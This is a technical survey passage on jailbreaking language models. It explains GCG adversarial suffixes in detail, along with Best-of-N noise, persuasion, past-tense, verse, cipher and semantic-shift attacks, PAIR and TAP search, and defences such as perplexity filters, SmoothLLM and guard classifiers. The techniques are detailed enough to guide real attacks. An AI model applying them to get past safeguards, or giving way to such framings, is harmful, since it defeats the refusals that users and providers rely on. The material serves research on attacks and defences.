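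Text is harder to attack this way because tokens are discrete. A pixel can go from brightness 120 to 121 and look the same, but tokens 120 and 121 may be unrelated words, with nothing in between. The model converts each token into a list of continuous numbers, and an attacker who can adjust those numbers directly will succeed easily. But the adjusted numbers usually match no real token, and public chatbots only accept text. Models that also take images were an easier target because the attacker could adjust the pixels instead.

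Jailbreaks have an advantage over adversarial images because they don't need to be subtle. An adversarial image is interesting because a person can't tell it from the original, and earlier attacks on text classifiers had to preserve the text's meaning. A chat model should refuse a forbidden request whatever text comes after it, so the attacker can add gibberish.

### Greedy coordinate gradient

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known method for finding such gibberish, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG). The attacker leaves the request unchanged and adds a suffix, which was 20 tokens long in the main experiments. A search then improves the suffix one token at a time.

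GCG's search scores each suffix by the probability of a chosen opening to the model's reply, one that agrees to the request and repeats it. For the publisher's reading assistant, the target might be "Sure, here is the name of the murderer". As with the agreeable openings that Wei and colleagues tested, a model that has started this way will usually go on to answer. GCG doesn't score a complete forbidden answer because a model could word that answer in many ways, and a suffix tuned to one answer would be no use for other requests. The target repeats the request because a suffix could make "Sure" alone very likely by changing the subject, for example by asking for a joke, and the model would then tell a joke instead of answering the request.

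If x is the request, s the suffix and y* the target opening, the loss is the negative log-probability of that opening:

$$\mathcal{L}(s) = -\log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x, s) = -\sum_{t=1}^{H} \log \pi_\theta(y^*_t \mid x, s, y^*_{<t})$$

In supervised fine-tuning, the developer changes the weights θ to reduce the same kind of loss, while a GCG attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the input.

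The obvious search would try every possible replacement at every position and keep the best, but with a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens that takes far too long. GCG uses the gradient to draw up a shortlist. It represents each position in the suffix as a row of zeros with a single one, which marks the current token, and calculates the gradient as though these entries could vary continuously. If g is the gradient at position i, then replacing the current token with token v changes the loss by roughly

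$$\mathcal{L}(s_{i \to v}) - \mathcal{L}(s) \approx g_{i,v} - g_{i,s_i}$$

The estimate is crude, because the gradient describes very small changes and swapping a whole token is a large one. GCG therefore takes the most promising replacements at each position, draws a random batch from them, and runs the model on each to get its true loss. It keeps the replacement with the lowest loss and repeats the process.

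As an example with invented numbers, suppose the vocabulary has only five words (lamp, river, seven, blue, under) and the suffix has two positions, both currently "lamp". The loss is 4.0, so the target opening has a probability of about 1.8%. There are eight possible single-word replacements. The attack uses the gradient to shortlist two for each position, then draws a random batch that contains three of those four.

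| Replacement | Change predicted by the gradient | True loss |
|---|---|---|
| First word becomes "river" | −1.5 | 4.3 |
| First word becomes "seven" | −0.8 | Not in the batch |
| Second word becomes "blue" | −1.1 | 2.9 |
| Second word becomes "under" | −0.6 | 3.6 |

The gradient favoured "river", but that word increases the loss, so GCG picks "blue" and the suffix becomes "lamp blue". The probability of the target opening rises to about 5.5%. In the next step, GCG calculates new gradients because changing the second word may have altered the effect of changing the first.

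GCG's experiments used a shortlist of 256 tokens for each position and batches of 512 candidates, and ran the search for 500 steps, for a total of 256,000 evaluations per suffix. An earlier method, AutoPrompt, was almost the same, but at each step it chose one position in advance and tested replacements only there. GCG's batch covers all positions, and this small difference mattered a good deal in the results.

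To find a universal suffix, the attacker adds up the losses for many requests j and, if wanted, several models m:

$$\min_s \sum_{m}\sum_{j} \mathcal{L}_{m,j}(s)$$

Zou and colleagues got better results by starting with one request and adding the next only when the suffix worked on all the earlier ones. A single search can directly use several models that have the same tokenizer, because their gradients refer to the same list of tokens.

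### What the suffixes achieved in 2023

Zou and colleagues built a benchmark called AdvBench with two parts, harmful behaviours and harmful strings. An attack succeeded on a behaviour if the model made a reasonable attempt at the request, and on a string if the model output that exact text. The strings averaged 16 tokens. On Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, GCG succeeded on 99 of 100 behaviours and 88 of 100 strings.

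The 88 strings are the more impressive result. AutoPrompt had already managed 95 of the behaviours on Vicuna, so the model was easy to jailbreak, but it had managed only 25 of the strings. On Meta's Llama 2, a harder target, GCG succeeded on 56 behaviours and 57 strings, compared with 45 and 3 for AutoPrompt. A universal suffix optimised on 25 behaviours worked on 98 of 100 new ones for Vicuna and 84 for Llama 2. Oddly, the universal suffix succeeded more often on Llama 2 than suffixes tailored to a single request.

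These were all white-box attacks. To test whether suffixes transfer to other models, Zou and colleagues optimised them on the open models Vicuna and Guanaco, then sent them to commercial models with 388 requests not used in the optimisation.

| Attack | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Suffix optimised on Vicuna | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0% | 31.7% |
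| Suffix optimised on Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| At least one of four suffixes works | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

The often-quoted 2.1% success rate for Claude applies to Claude 2. The older Claude 1 complied with almost half the requests. The PaLM-2 figures are somewhat generous, because an attack counted as successful if any of eight sampled answers complied. Longer searches could make transfer worse. Success on other models rose during the first half of a run and then fell, even as the loss on the source models kept slowly improving, which suggests that the suffix was overfitting to the source models.

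The searches sometimes produced readable text. One started from an arbitrary string and ended with a suffix containing a recognisable instruction to begin with agreement, the behaviour the search was optimising for. Ordinary rephrasing also contributed to the results in the paper that made gibberish suffixes famous. When the suffixes failed on GPT-3.5, one of the researchers spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request and got the model to comply with nearly all of them.

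### Why suffixes transfer to some models

Zou and colleagues warned that newer models might not resist transferred attacks as well as they seemed to. Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's answers, which made it in part a distilled copy of GPT-3.5. Researchers already knew that attacks on image classifiers transfer much better between a model and its distilled copy than between independent models. This might explain why the attacks succeeded more often on GPT-3.5 than on Claude 2, which had no such relationship to Vicuna. Claude's chat interface also seemed to have a filter that blocked some requests before the model answered. Zou and colleagues suggested distilling Claude and GPT-4 in the same way to see whether transfer improved.

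Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, ran a version of this test on open models. They first compared 20 models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, using 33 types of jailbreak on 313 harmful requests. To measure how alike two models are, they took 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded, for each prompt, which 100 others each model represented most similarly. If G and G′ are the two sets of neighbouring pairs, the similarity is the share they have in common:

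$$\text{similarity} = \frac{|G \cap G'|}{|G \cup G'|}$$

Jailbreaks that worked strongly on one model tended to work on similar models. Transfer was never weak between highly similar models, though it was also strong between some dissimilar ones.

The researchers then trained one model to imitate another's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. For the largest pair, this raised the similarity between the two models from 0.28 to 0.42. In all three pairs tested, GCG suffixes optimised on the imitator after this training transferred better to the original than suffixes optimised on it before. The imitator was not trained on the original's answers to harmful requests, so the weakness they share can't come from copying unsafe answers.

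This makes the explanation for GPT-3.5 much more plausible, though Claude 2's low rate could also be due to its safety training or filter. It also means that an attacker can improve transfer to a closed model by collecting its answers to harmless questions, which any customer can do.

### Filtering out improbable text

Gibberish has an obvious weakness, which is that it looks like gibberish. A defender can measure this with perplexity, a score for how improbable a text is according to a language model. For a text of n tokens,

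$$\log \mathrm{ppl}(x) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

Perplexity is 10 if the model gives each token a probability of one in ten, and 10,000 if the tokens are so out of place that each has a probability of one in ten thousand. The filter blocks any prompt whose perplexity is above a threshold. A windowed version scores short stretches separately, so that a long, normal request doesn't lower the score of a short, strange suffix.

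Jain and colleagues set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any plain AdvBench request. No GCG prompts got through on four of the five models they tested, and 1% did on the fifth. But the plain filter also blocked about 6% of ordinary instructions, and the windowed one blocked about 9%. Few companies would turn away that many legitimate users, so they suggest using the filter to flag prompts for a closer look.

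An attacker who knows about the filter can write it into the search. Jain and colleagues tried this adaptive attack by adding the perplexity to the loss, with a weight α:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{target}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ppl}}$$

With α at 0.1, the suffixes nearly always passed the plain filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed one. With a larger α, the attack stopped working because GCG couldn't find text that was both fluent and effective. Shortening the suffix from 20 tokens to 10 raised the average success rate from 32% to 52%, and the share that passed the windowed filter from 17% to 32%. Even so, at most about a third of these attacks could have succeeded against a model behind the windowed filter.

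In image recognition, an attacker would expect to satisfy both goals quickly. Zou and colleagues had predicted the same for text, since detectors for adversarial images had "universally failed". Jain and colleagues found that attackers had a much smaller advantage with text, mainly because searching over tokens takes so much computation. They estimated that GCG needs five to six orders of magnitude more computation than an attack on an image classifier. They left open whether someone would find a better search method.

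One response to perplexity filters was to have a language model write the attack, as PAIR does, instead of editing tokens. *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models*, a 2025 paper on another defence, notes that these filters easily isolate GCG prompts but are less effective against other attacks.

### Breaking the suffix with random changes

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) exploits a different weakness, that a GCG suffix depends on its exact characters. Changing a tenth of them at random can bring the suffix's success rate below 1%, while a normal question is usually still understandable with a few typos.

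SmoothLLM makes N copies of the prompt and randomly changes a fraction q of the characters in each. It changes the whole prompt, because it has no way of knowing where a suffix might be. The model answers every copy, a judge decides which answers are jailbroken, and the system returns an answer from the majority. With a tie, it returns a safe one. If α is now the probability that a changed copy fails to jailbreak the model, the defence works with probability

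$$P(\text{safe}) = \sum_{t=\lceil N/2 \rceil}^{N}\binom{N}{t}\alpha^{t}(1-\alpha)^{N-t}$$

If α is 0.8, a single changed copy would be safe 80% of the time. With two copies, the attack has to succeed on both, so the answer is safe 96% of the time. With ten copies, this rises to 99.4%.

The measured results follow this pattern. GCG succeeded against undefended Vicuna 98% of the time and undefended Llama 2 about half the time. When SmoothLLM used two copies of the prompt and swapped a tenth of the characters, the rates fell to 13.9% and 3.1%. With more than six copies, both were below 1%. Robey and colleagues also tested an adaptive attack. GCG can't calculate gradients through random character changes, so they optimised suffixes against an approximation of SmoothLLM that allowed it. These suffixes were no stronger than ordinary ones, which is encouraging but only rules out the one adaptive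 attack they tried.

The defence needs at most about 20 queries, compared with GCG's 256,000, but a provider would have to run them for every prompt, including harmless ones. The random changes also hurt normal performance. With 20 copies and only 5% of characters changed, Vicuna's accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 77.4% to 71.9%. A variant that answers the original prompt whenever the vote finds no attack avoided the loss on a test of instruction-following. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*, a 2024 paper, proposes rewording the prompt without changing its meaning, on the grounds that character changes can leave the model unable to understand ordinary questions.

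SmoothLLM does less against fluent attacks, because a persuasive story with typing errors is still persuasive. It cut PAIR's success by 60% on average across four models, more than the perplexity filter's 32% but far short of the near-total protection against GCG.

### Noise without gradients

Random changes to a harmful request can also make a model comply. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) scrambled some letters in a request, capitalised others at random, altered a few characters, and sent the result to the model. If the model refused, they tried a new random version, up to 10,000 times. The method needs only the model's answers, without gradients or a second model to write prompts.

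The test used 159 requests from a public benchmark. GPT-4o judged the responses, and people checked every apparent success. With 10,000 tries per request, the attack succeeded on 89% of requests for GPT-4o, 78% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. When asked once in plain text, Claude complied with 0.6% of requests and Gemini with none. With only 100 tries per request, the attack succeeded on 41% for Claude and, at a cost of $9, on 50% for GPT-4o.

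Success grew with the number of tries N in a regular way, close to the power law

$$-\log(\mathrm{ASR}) = aN^{-b}$$

where ASR is the attack success rate and a and b are constants fitted to each model. A curve drawn through Claude's two figures, 41% at 100 tries and 78% at 10,000, has b at about 0.28, so that each tenfold increase in tries nearly halves the left-hand side. It puts the rate at 1,000 tries at about 63%. Hughes and colleagues fitted such curves to the first 1,000 tries and predicted the success rate at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points for text, though they tended to underestimate the highest rates. A developer can use this to estimate what a richer attacker could do without paying for the full attack. The curve suggests that every request would eventually get through, but nobody has checked it at much larger N.

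Part of the effect is that models' answers vary randomly, so a model may comply once in many tries. Changing the text also raises the success rate a lot. With 500 tries, altered requests succeeded 3.5 to 22 times as often as repeats of the original, depending on the model. The successful versions had nothing obvious in common, and when the researchers resent a successful prompt, it worked only 46% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 15% on Gemini 1.5 Pro. GCG finds a particular string that makes compliance likely, whereas Best-of-N mostly gives the model many slightly different chances to make a mistake. Blocking the strings that worked in Best-of-N would therefore achieve little. A provider would do better to watch for a user who sends thousands of versions of the same request.

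The same approach worked on other kinds of input. Varying the font, size and position of a request written in an image jailbroke GPT-4o on 56% of requests, and varying the speed, pitch and background noise of a spoken request jailbroke its voice version on 71%. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and the rates are weak evidence of how their successors would respond.

### Optimised noise on models of 2025 and 2026

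On recent models, GCG has done much worse than it did on Vicuna. In *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran it directly on gpt-oss-20b with full access to the weights. It succeeded on 4% of AdvBench requests and 12% of a set of harmful coding requests. But they ran only 200 steps of 100 candidates, less than a tenth of the evaluations Zou and colleagues used, so a larger search would probably do better. Shukla and colleagues had far more success on the same model with well-chosen hand-written prompts, though they used different requests and a different judge.

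Tan and colleagues also show that an attack's measured success rate depends heavily on how the model's answers are judged. A common shortcut counts any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success. On a small Qwen model, GCG's success rate was 93% under this rule but 63% when GPT-4o checked the same answers for harmful content. On Llama 3.2 1B, a modified search raised the rate under the shortcut from 69% to 74%, but GPT-4o's judgments showed no clear improvement. Some of the many reported improvements to GCG may also appear only under the shortcut.

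An attacker can't run GCG directly on a closed model and has to rely on transfer. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, tested this with prompt injections. They surrounded instructions with GCG tokens, hid them in emails, files and other material an AI agent would read, and checked whether the agent followed the instructions. They optimised the tokens on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and then tried the successful ones on larger models.

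| Target model | Tailored to one task | Universal |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Below 2% | Below 2% |

The suffixes transferred well within the Qwen family but hardly at all outside it, which fits what Angell and colleagues found about similarity. An agent that sends an email for an attacker would also send it for its user, so these rates don't measure how often a model refuses to give harmful information. The tokens also came from one small model, whereas Zou and colleagues got their best transfer by combining several.

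GCG's gradient also turned out to be unnecessary. When Hofer and colleagues replaced its gradient-based shortlist with randomly chosen tokens and kept the rest of the method, the attack succeeded about 33% of the time on Qwen3-4B, compared with 25% for the standard version. The modified attack still worked by trial and error, using the loss to score each attempt, so the garbled text seems to come more from editing single tokens than from using gradients. The position of the tokens also mattered. *Beyond Suffixes*, a 2026 paper, tests GCG tokens placed before the request as well as after it. In one of Hofer and colleagues' test environments, splitting the tokens between both sides of the request succeeded about 14% of the time, compared with 3% for a suffix alone.

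A search that produced readable text did even better. In TAP, a method related to PAIR, one language model writes several versions of an attack, a second scores them, and the search continues from the best. With GPT-5 as the writer, TAP succeeded 45% of the time on Qwen3-4B, compared with 24% for GCG, and took less than half as long to attack a single task. When GPT-5 was the target, TAP's success rate was about 5%, but its universal version worked at least once on 30% of the tasks.

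## How do attacks hide intent in fluent language?

The readable prompts that outperformed optimised gibberish in Hofer and colleagues' tests work at the semantic level. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) defines a semantic jailbreak as a fluent prompt, with a perplexity in the range of ordinary text, that contains no short string whose removal would stop the attack. A GCG prompt has neither property. Its suffix is gibberish, and deleting it leaves a plain request that the model refuses. When a reader asks for the ending of the detective novel in the form of a fable, the fable is part of the request itself, so there is no separate string to delete.

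### Defences built for gibberish

Pratap and colleagues tested whether defences designed around the weaknesses of attacks like GCG also stop attacks that lack those weaknesses. They collected 100 jailbreak prompts, mostly from public sources such as Reddit and Discord, and tried them on six open-weight models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. The guard classifier Llama Guard 3 labelled the answers, and three people checked some of the labels. For each defence, the researchers wrote down beforehand which assumption it relied on and the results they expected if that assumption was false.

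Two of the defences were SmoothLLM and a perplexity filter. A third, Semantic Smoothing, has a model reword the prompt seven times and takes a vote on the answers. Self-Denoised Smoothing hides 30% of the tokens at random, asks the model to fill in the gaps, and votes over seven such versions. Erase-and-Check deletes more and more text from the end of the prompt and runs a filter on each shortened version. If an attacker has added a suffix s of at most d tokens to a harmful request P, one of those versions is P itself. This gives the defence a guarantee,

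$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{EC}(P+s)] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{harmful}(P)] \qquad \text{for } |s| \le d$$

which means that it catches requests with a suffix at least as often as the filter catches the same requests without one. The guarantee doesn't apply to a prompt that has no suffix to remove.

| Defence | Average attack success, six models | Phi-4 | Granite 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.3% | 24% | 56% |
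| SmoothLLM | 15.2% | 38% | 49% |
| Erase-and-Check | 13.2% | 20% | 43% |
| Self-Denoised Smoothing | 10.7% | 36% | 28% |
| Semantic Smoothing | 16.0% | 32% | 62.5% |
| Perplexity filter | 11.5% | 11% | 52% |

Four of the models refused all 100 prompts without any defence, so the averages depend mostly on Microsoft's Phi-4 and IBM's Granite 4.1. No defence protected both well. The perplexity score flagged none of 3,000 test records at any of five thresholds, although a cruder token-ratio check run alongside it blocked some. Erase-and-Check let through the same share of attacks whether it deleted 10% or 50% of the prompt, as expected if the harmful meaning is spread throughout the text. Self-Denoised Smoothing has a more basic problem, because the model can usually restore a whole role-play prompt, including the attack, from 70% of it.

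Pratap and colleagues also conclude that a defence can make a model less safe, and their main example is Phi-4's rise from 24% to 38% under SmoothLLM. The evidence is thin. They report a p-value of 0.03 for this rise, but they made 30 comparisons without correcting for the number, and a p-value that low should turn up about once in 30 comparisons by chance. Erase-and-Check can only block a prompt or pass it on unchanged, yet the rate for DeepSeek's model rose from 0% to 11% under it. Variation between runs or mistakes by the judge can therefore produce changes almost as large as Phi-4's. The largest change in the table is an improvement, Granite's fall to 28% under Self-Denoised Smoothing.

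The audit is more convincing in its main finding that these defences did little against fluent prompts, even though nobody had adapted the prompts to evade them.

### Persuasion, fiction and the past tense

Some semantic attacks leave the request readable but change the reason or setting given for it. For example, a reader who wants to know the name of a novel's murderer might tell the publisher's AI assistant that she runs a book group for recent widows and has to know whether the husband did it.

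Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*, systematically tested persuasion as an attack, using a list of 40 techniques from social science that included expert endorsement, flattery, time pressure and threats. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 100 to 230 examples to rewrite any plain request using a named technique. GPT-4 rated how harmful the answers were from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a success. Within ten trials per request, the attack succeeded on more than 92% of requests against each of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. Other automated attacks that write fluent prompts hardly ever succeeded on that Llama 2 model, though they used different requests.

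*Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) argues that persuasion works because models learn patterns of social influence from the human dialogue they train on. People in that dialogue tend to help when given a good reason, so including one in a prompt makes help the more likely continuation. *Uncovering the Persuasive Fingerprint of LLMs in Jailbreaking Attacks* (2025) reports that different appeals work best on different models. A developer who trains a model to resist false claims of authority therefore can't assume it will also resist flattery.

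*Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (2024) found that models that refuse a question about how to do something may answer if the user only changes it to ask how people did it in the past. The paper attributes this to refusal training examples that rarely include the past tense. Fine-tuning on past-tense examples can teach a model to refuse them too, so the gap is easy to close once someone has found it, but it is harder to predict where the next one will be. The paper says that refusal training carries over well from one language to another, and suggests that this is because a model represents the same idea similarly in different languages but must represent different tenses differently.

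Attacks that use fiction often give the model a task as well. *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (2026) describes an attack in which a story contains the forbidden request in disguise and the prompt asks for an analysis of the plot. In our example, a reader might supply a tale about a fox and a heron and ask for a scholarly breakdown of what each animal did, which the model can't properly provide without giving away the ending. The paper attributes the attack's success to the unfamiliar style and to competing objectives, because the model has a legitimate-looking task to finish. Forty such tales succeeded 94% of the time on both Qwen3-Max and Llama 4 Scout.

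### Requests in verse

In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) rewrote harmful requests as poems. They wrote 20 by hand, in English and Italian, each a short scene that ends with an explicit instruction. A harmless example they provide describes a baker's oven and then asks how to make a layer cake. They sent every poem once to each of 25 models from nine companies, and on average 62% succeeded.

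Twenty poems by people trying to write good attacks are weak evidence about verse in general, so the researchers also had DeepSeek-R1 turn 1,200 harmful requests from a public benchmark into verse. They gave it a fixed instruction and five of their own poems as style examples. Each new poem can be compared with its prose original.

| Model | Hand-written poems | Benchmark requests in prose | The same requests in verse |
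|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 10% | 67% |
| DeepSeek V3.2-Exp | 95% | 8% | 72% |
| Qwen3-Max | 90% | 3% | 55% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 70% | 5% | 43% |
| Grok 4 | 35% | 16% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 35% | 2% | 5% |
| GPT-5 | 10% | 1% | 6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 2% | 1% |
| Average of all 25 | 62% | 8% | 43% |

The company that built a model predicted the attack's success better than the model's size did. Verse multiplied the success rate on Qwen3-Max by almost 19, but it worked only 6% of the time on GPT-5, so the word "universal" in the paper's title overstates the result. Bisconti and colleagues point out that smaller models from the same company often refused more. GPT-5 nano refused all 20 hand-written poems. A small model may not understand the metaphor well enough to find the request in it, much as GPT-3.5 couldn't read Base64. But smaller models didn't always refuse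 more, since Grok 4 refused more of the hand-written poems than Grok 4 Fast.

Three open-weight models judged the answers by majority vote, and people labelled 600 of them as a check. Bisconti and colleagues think their rates are probably too low because they labelled cautiously, but this is doubtful because they counted any cooperative engagement with a harmful request as unsafe and cite evidence that model judges tend to exaggerate harm. The comparison between prose and verse is more reliable than either rate alone because the same judges labelled both. A study of verse in Portuguese, *Adversarial versification in portuguese as a jailbreak operator in LLMs* (2025), notes that the poetry paper had not been peer reviewed when it attracted press coverage.

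Some of the same researchers later tested other styles in *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (Galisai, Cifani and colleagues, 2026). They had a model rewrite harmful requests as theology, bureaucratic prose, stream of consciousness and other literary forms, each with an interpretive task attached. Across 31 models, 3.8% of the plain requests succeeded, compared with about 55% of the rewritten ones. Success rates for the rewritten requests ranged from 37% to 65% depending on the style. They also varied by company, from 17% for Anthropic's models, the lowest, to around 42% for OpenAI's and above 65% for several others. All of these attacks use a single message and need no feedback from the target.

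In *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs*, Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues (2026) studied what makes verse effective against one model, Qwen3-14B, which answered 10% of the requests in prose and 47% of the same requests in verse. In 30 pairs of poems and prose prompts, they removed one poetic device at a time from the poems and added it to the prose. Removing rhyme turned five unsafe answers into refusals. Adding rhyme to the prose turned seven refusals into unsafe answers, but each time the writer had replaced an alarming word with a milder one to get the rhyme, and the milder word caused the change. No single device proved necessary or sufficient.

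They also tested whether the model fails to detect that a prompt is a poem. For the first 50 tokens of each answer, they recorded how much attention the model gave to different kinds of word in the prompt, such as figurative language, harmful content and punctuation. A simple classifier using these measurements could tell poems from prose almost perfectly, but it was much worse at predicting which prompts would succeed. So the model does detect the unusual form, but this doesn't seem to help it detect the harm. However, attention is only part of what happens inside a model, and this result comes from only one model.

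### An innocent word with a new meaning

If alarming words trigger many refusals, an attacker can try removing those words and conveying their meaning through context. Suppose a reader writes a few sentences about the detective novel, using "postman" in place of "murderer" throughout, and then asks for the postman's name. The final question doesn't mention a crime, but a capable model can work out what it means from the earlier sentences, as a person would.

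Attacks that rely on this are called semantic-shift jailbreaks. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ICO*, reported that an earlier version succeeded about 37.5% of the time on average. To find out why it didn't succeed more often, they replaced the harmful terms in 120 requests with a neutral placeholder, wrote ten random contexts for each, and asked four models what the resulting question meant. Each model recovered the full original meaning in only 20% to 32% of cases. The attack often failed because the model had misunderstood the question.

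The attack succeeded more often when the model understood the disguised request. The rate of full success was higher for contexts that conveyed the whole meaning than for those that conveyed little of it, but the difference ranged from only 1.3 percentage points to as much as 22.5.

Zhu and colleagues' own method uses a second model to revise the context after each failed attempt, based on what the target's answer suggests it misinterpreted. The method succeeded 74.6% of the time on average across eight models. The text-only targets included small, cheap models such as GPT-5.4 Nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, so the figure may not hold for the companies' strongest models. A list of banned words doesn't work against this attack. A filter has to analyze the context and question together to infer what the substituted word stands for, or else check the answer, where the meaning is harder to hide.

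### Ciphers, rare languages and ASCII art

Re-encoding goes further by changing the form of every word. Sorokoletova and colleagues classify verse as a case of mismatched generalization, along with three earlier re-encoding attacks: encoded requests, translation into languages with little training text, and ASCII art.

In a cipher attack, the attacker encodes the request with a rule that the model can reverse. If the rule moves each letter forward by one, "fox" becomes "gpy". A filter that searches for "fox" won't match the encoded text, but a model trained on many explanations of ciphers can decode it. As with Base64, the attack works only on models that decode well, so a cipher that fails on one generation of models may work on the next.

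Translation needs no rule, because the model already knows the language. The attacker chooses a language common enough in the training text for the model to understand, but rare or absent in the safety examples. This seems to conflict with the past-tense paper's claim that refusals carry over between languages, but both can be true if the model's representation of a language grows closer to its English one as it sees more text in that language. Refusals would then carry over well to French but poorly to a language with few written sources. The obvious fix is to add safety examples in the languages where refusals are weak, but this has to be done for each language.

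ASCII art hides a word by drawing it. An F made of hash signs takes up five or six lines, but the model receives only runs of hashes and spaces, so it has to reconstruct the two-dimensional letter from a one-dimensional sequence. Usually the attacker draws only the sensitive word and types the rest of the request normally. A filter that looks for words misses the drawing, and a filter that decodes ciphers would too, because the drawing isn't a cipher.

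### Letting a model search for the wording

Writing a good story or a persuasive excuse takes skill, and until 2023 people wrote most fluent jailbreaks. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced PAIR, a method that uses a language model to write them. An attacker model proposes a prompt, a target model answers it, and a judge scores the answer. If the score shows that the answer doesn't provide the requested content, the attacker receives its prompt, the answer and the score, writes a short assessment of what went wrong, and tries again.

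In our example, the attacker might begin by telling the reading assistant that it is only logical to reveal the ending. The assistant refuses, saying this would spoil the book for anyone who hasn't finished it. The attacker can use that reply in the next attempt by claiming to be the editor, who has read the book many times and is checking the blurb. Each attempt starts a new conversation, so the target receives every attack as a single message.

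Chao and colleagues ran 30 of these searches in parallel for each request, with at most three attempts each. They wrote separate instructions for logical argument, claims of authority and role-play, and probably used each set for a third of the searches. PAIR jailbroke GPT-4 on 48% of 100 requests and Gemini Pro on 73%, with an average of about 24 queries per success for both models. GCG uses around 256,000 queries. But PAIR succeeded on only 4% of requests with Llama 2, 3% with Claude Instant 1.2 and none with Claude 2.1.

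PAIR's prompts also transferred better than GCG's gibberish. Of the prompts that worked on Vicuna, 27% of PAIR's also worked on GPT-4, compared with 4% of GCG's. A false claim to be the editor means the same thing to every model, whereas a suffix depends on the weights it was fitted to. Chao and colleagues describe PAIR's prompts as semantic. The prompts also meet the definition of semantic jailbreaks given by Pratap and colleagues, who nonetheless class PAIR with GCG as an attack that leaves statistically odd text.

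*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) introduced TAP, which turns the search into a tree. In each round, the attacker writes four variations of each prompt it has kept. An evaluator model discards any that no longer match the original request, which saves queries to the target. The remaining prompts go to the target, the evaluator scores the answers from 1 to 10, and the ten best prompts advance to the next round. The search ends when an answer scores 10 or after ten rounds.

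The tests used 50 requests, with GPT-4 as the judge. The last column gives TAP's success when Llama Guard, an early guard classifier, checked each prompt and answer together and replaced unsafe answers with a refusal.

| Target | PAIR | Queries | TAP | Queries | TAP with Llama Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 60% | 39.6 | 90% | 28.8 | 84% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 44% | 47.1 | 84% | 22.5 | 80% |
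| GPT-4o | 78% | 40.3 | 94% | 16.2 | 96% |
| Gemini Pro | 81% | 11.3 | 96% | 12.4 | 90% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 24% | 55.0 | 60% | 116.2 | 44% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 60.0 | 4% | 66.4 | 0% |

Branching accounts for most of the gain. Without it, TAP's success on GPT-4 Turbo fell from 84% to 48%, even with repeated runs to make up for the fewer queries. Without the check for off-topic prompts, success fell to 72% and the number of queries more than doubled. Off-topic prompts can then fill all ten places in a round, leaving no room for on-topic ones.

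These targets are all from 2024 or earlier. TAP did far worse against GPT-5 in Hofer and colleagues' prompt injection tests, but researchers still use it as a starting point. *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (2026) builds on the same search and has the attacker write as different personas. Other attackers plan whole conversations instead of single messages.

### What it costs to read intent

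A defence against fluent attacks has to judge what a prompt asks for, or what an answer provides, regardless of the wording. Llama Guard was designed to do this, but it made little difference on most models in the table above. A test by Chao and colleagues helps explain why. They compared six possible judges for PAIR on 100 prompts and answers that three experts had labelled. Llama Guard missed 47% of the jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 7% of the other answers. GPT-4 missed only 7% but wrongly flagged 16%. An automated attacker that keeps rewriting its prompt will eventually produce a jailbreak that Llama Guard misses.

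A provider can't simply choose the strictest judge, because nearly all of its users' requests are harmless and a stricter judge may block more of them. Suppose one request in 1,000 is a jailbreak. A guard with Llama Guard's error rates would have about an even chance of catching it and would block around 70 harmless requests. A guard with GPT-4's rates would very probably catch it, but would block around 160. These numbers are only illustrative, because Chao and colleagues' answers all came from harmful requests, some of which the target had refused. A guard would probably make fewer mistakes on everyday requests.

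Pratap and colleagues' sixth defence, a monitor that reads the whole conversation after each of four turns, missed most jailbreaks and also raised false alarms. It flagged 12% of the conversations that ended in a jailbreak and 15% of those that didn't. The second figure doesn't measure how often the monitor would flag ordinary users, because those conversations were failed attacks.

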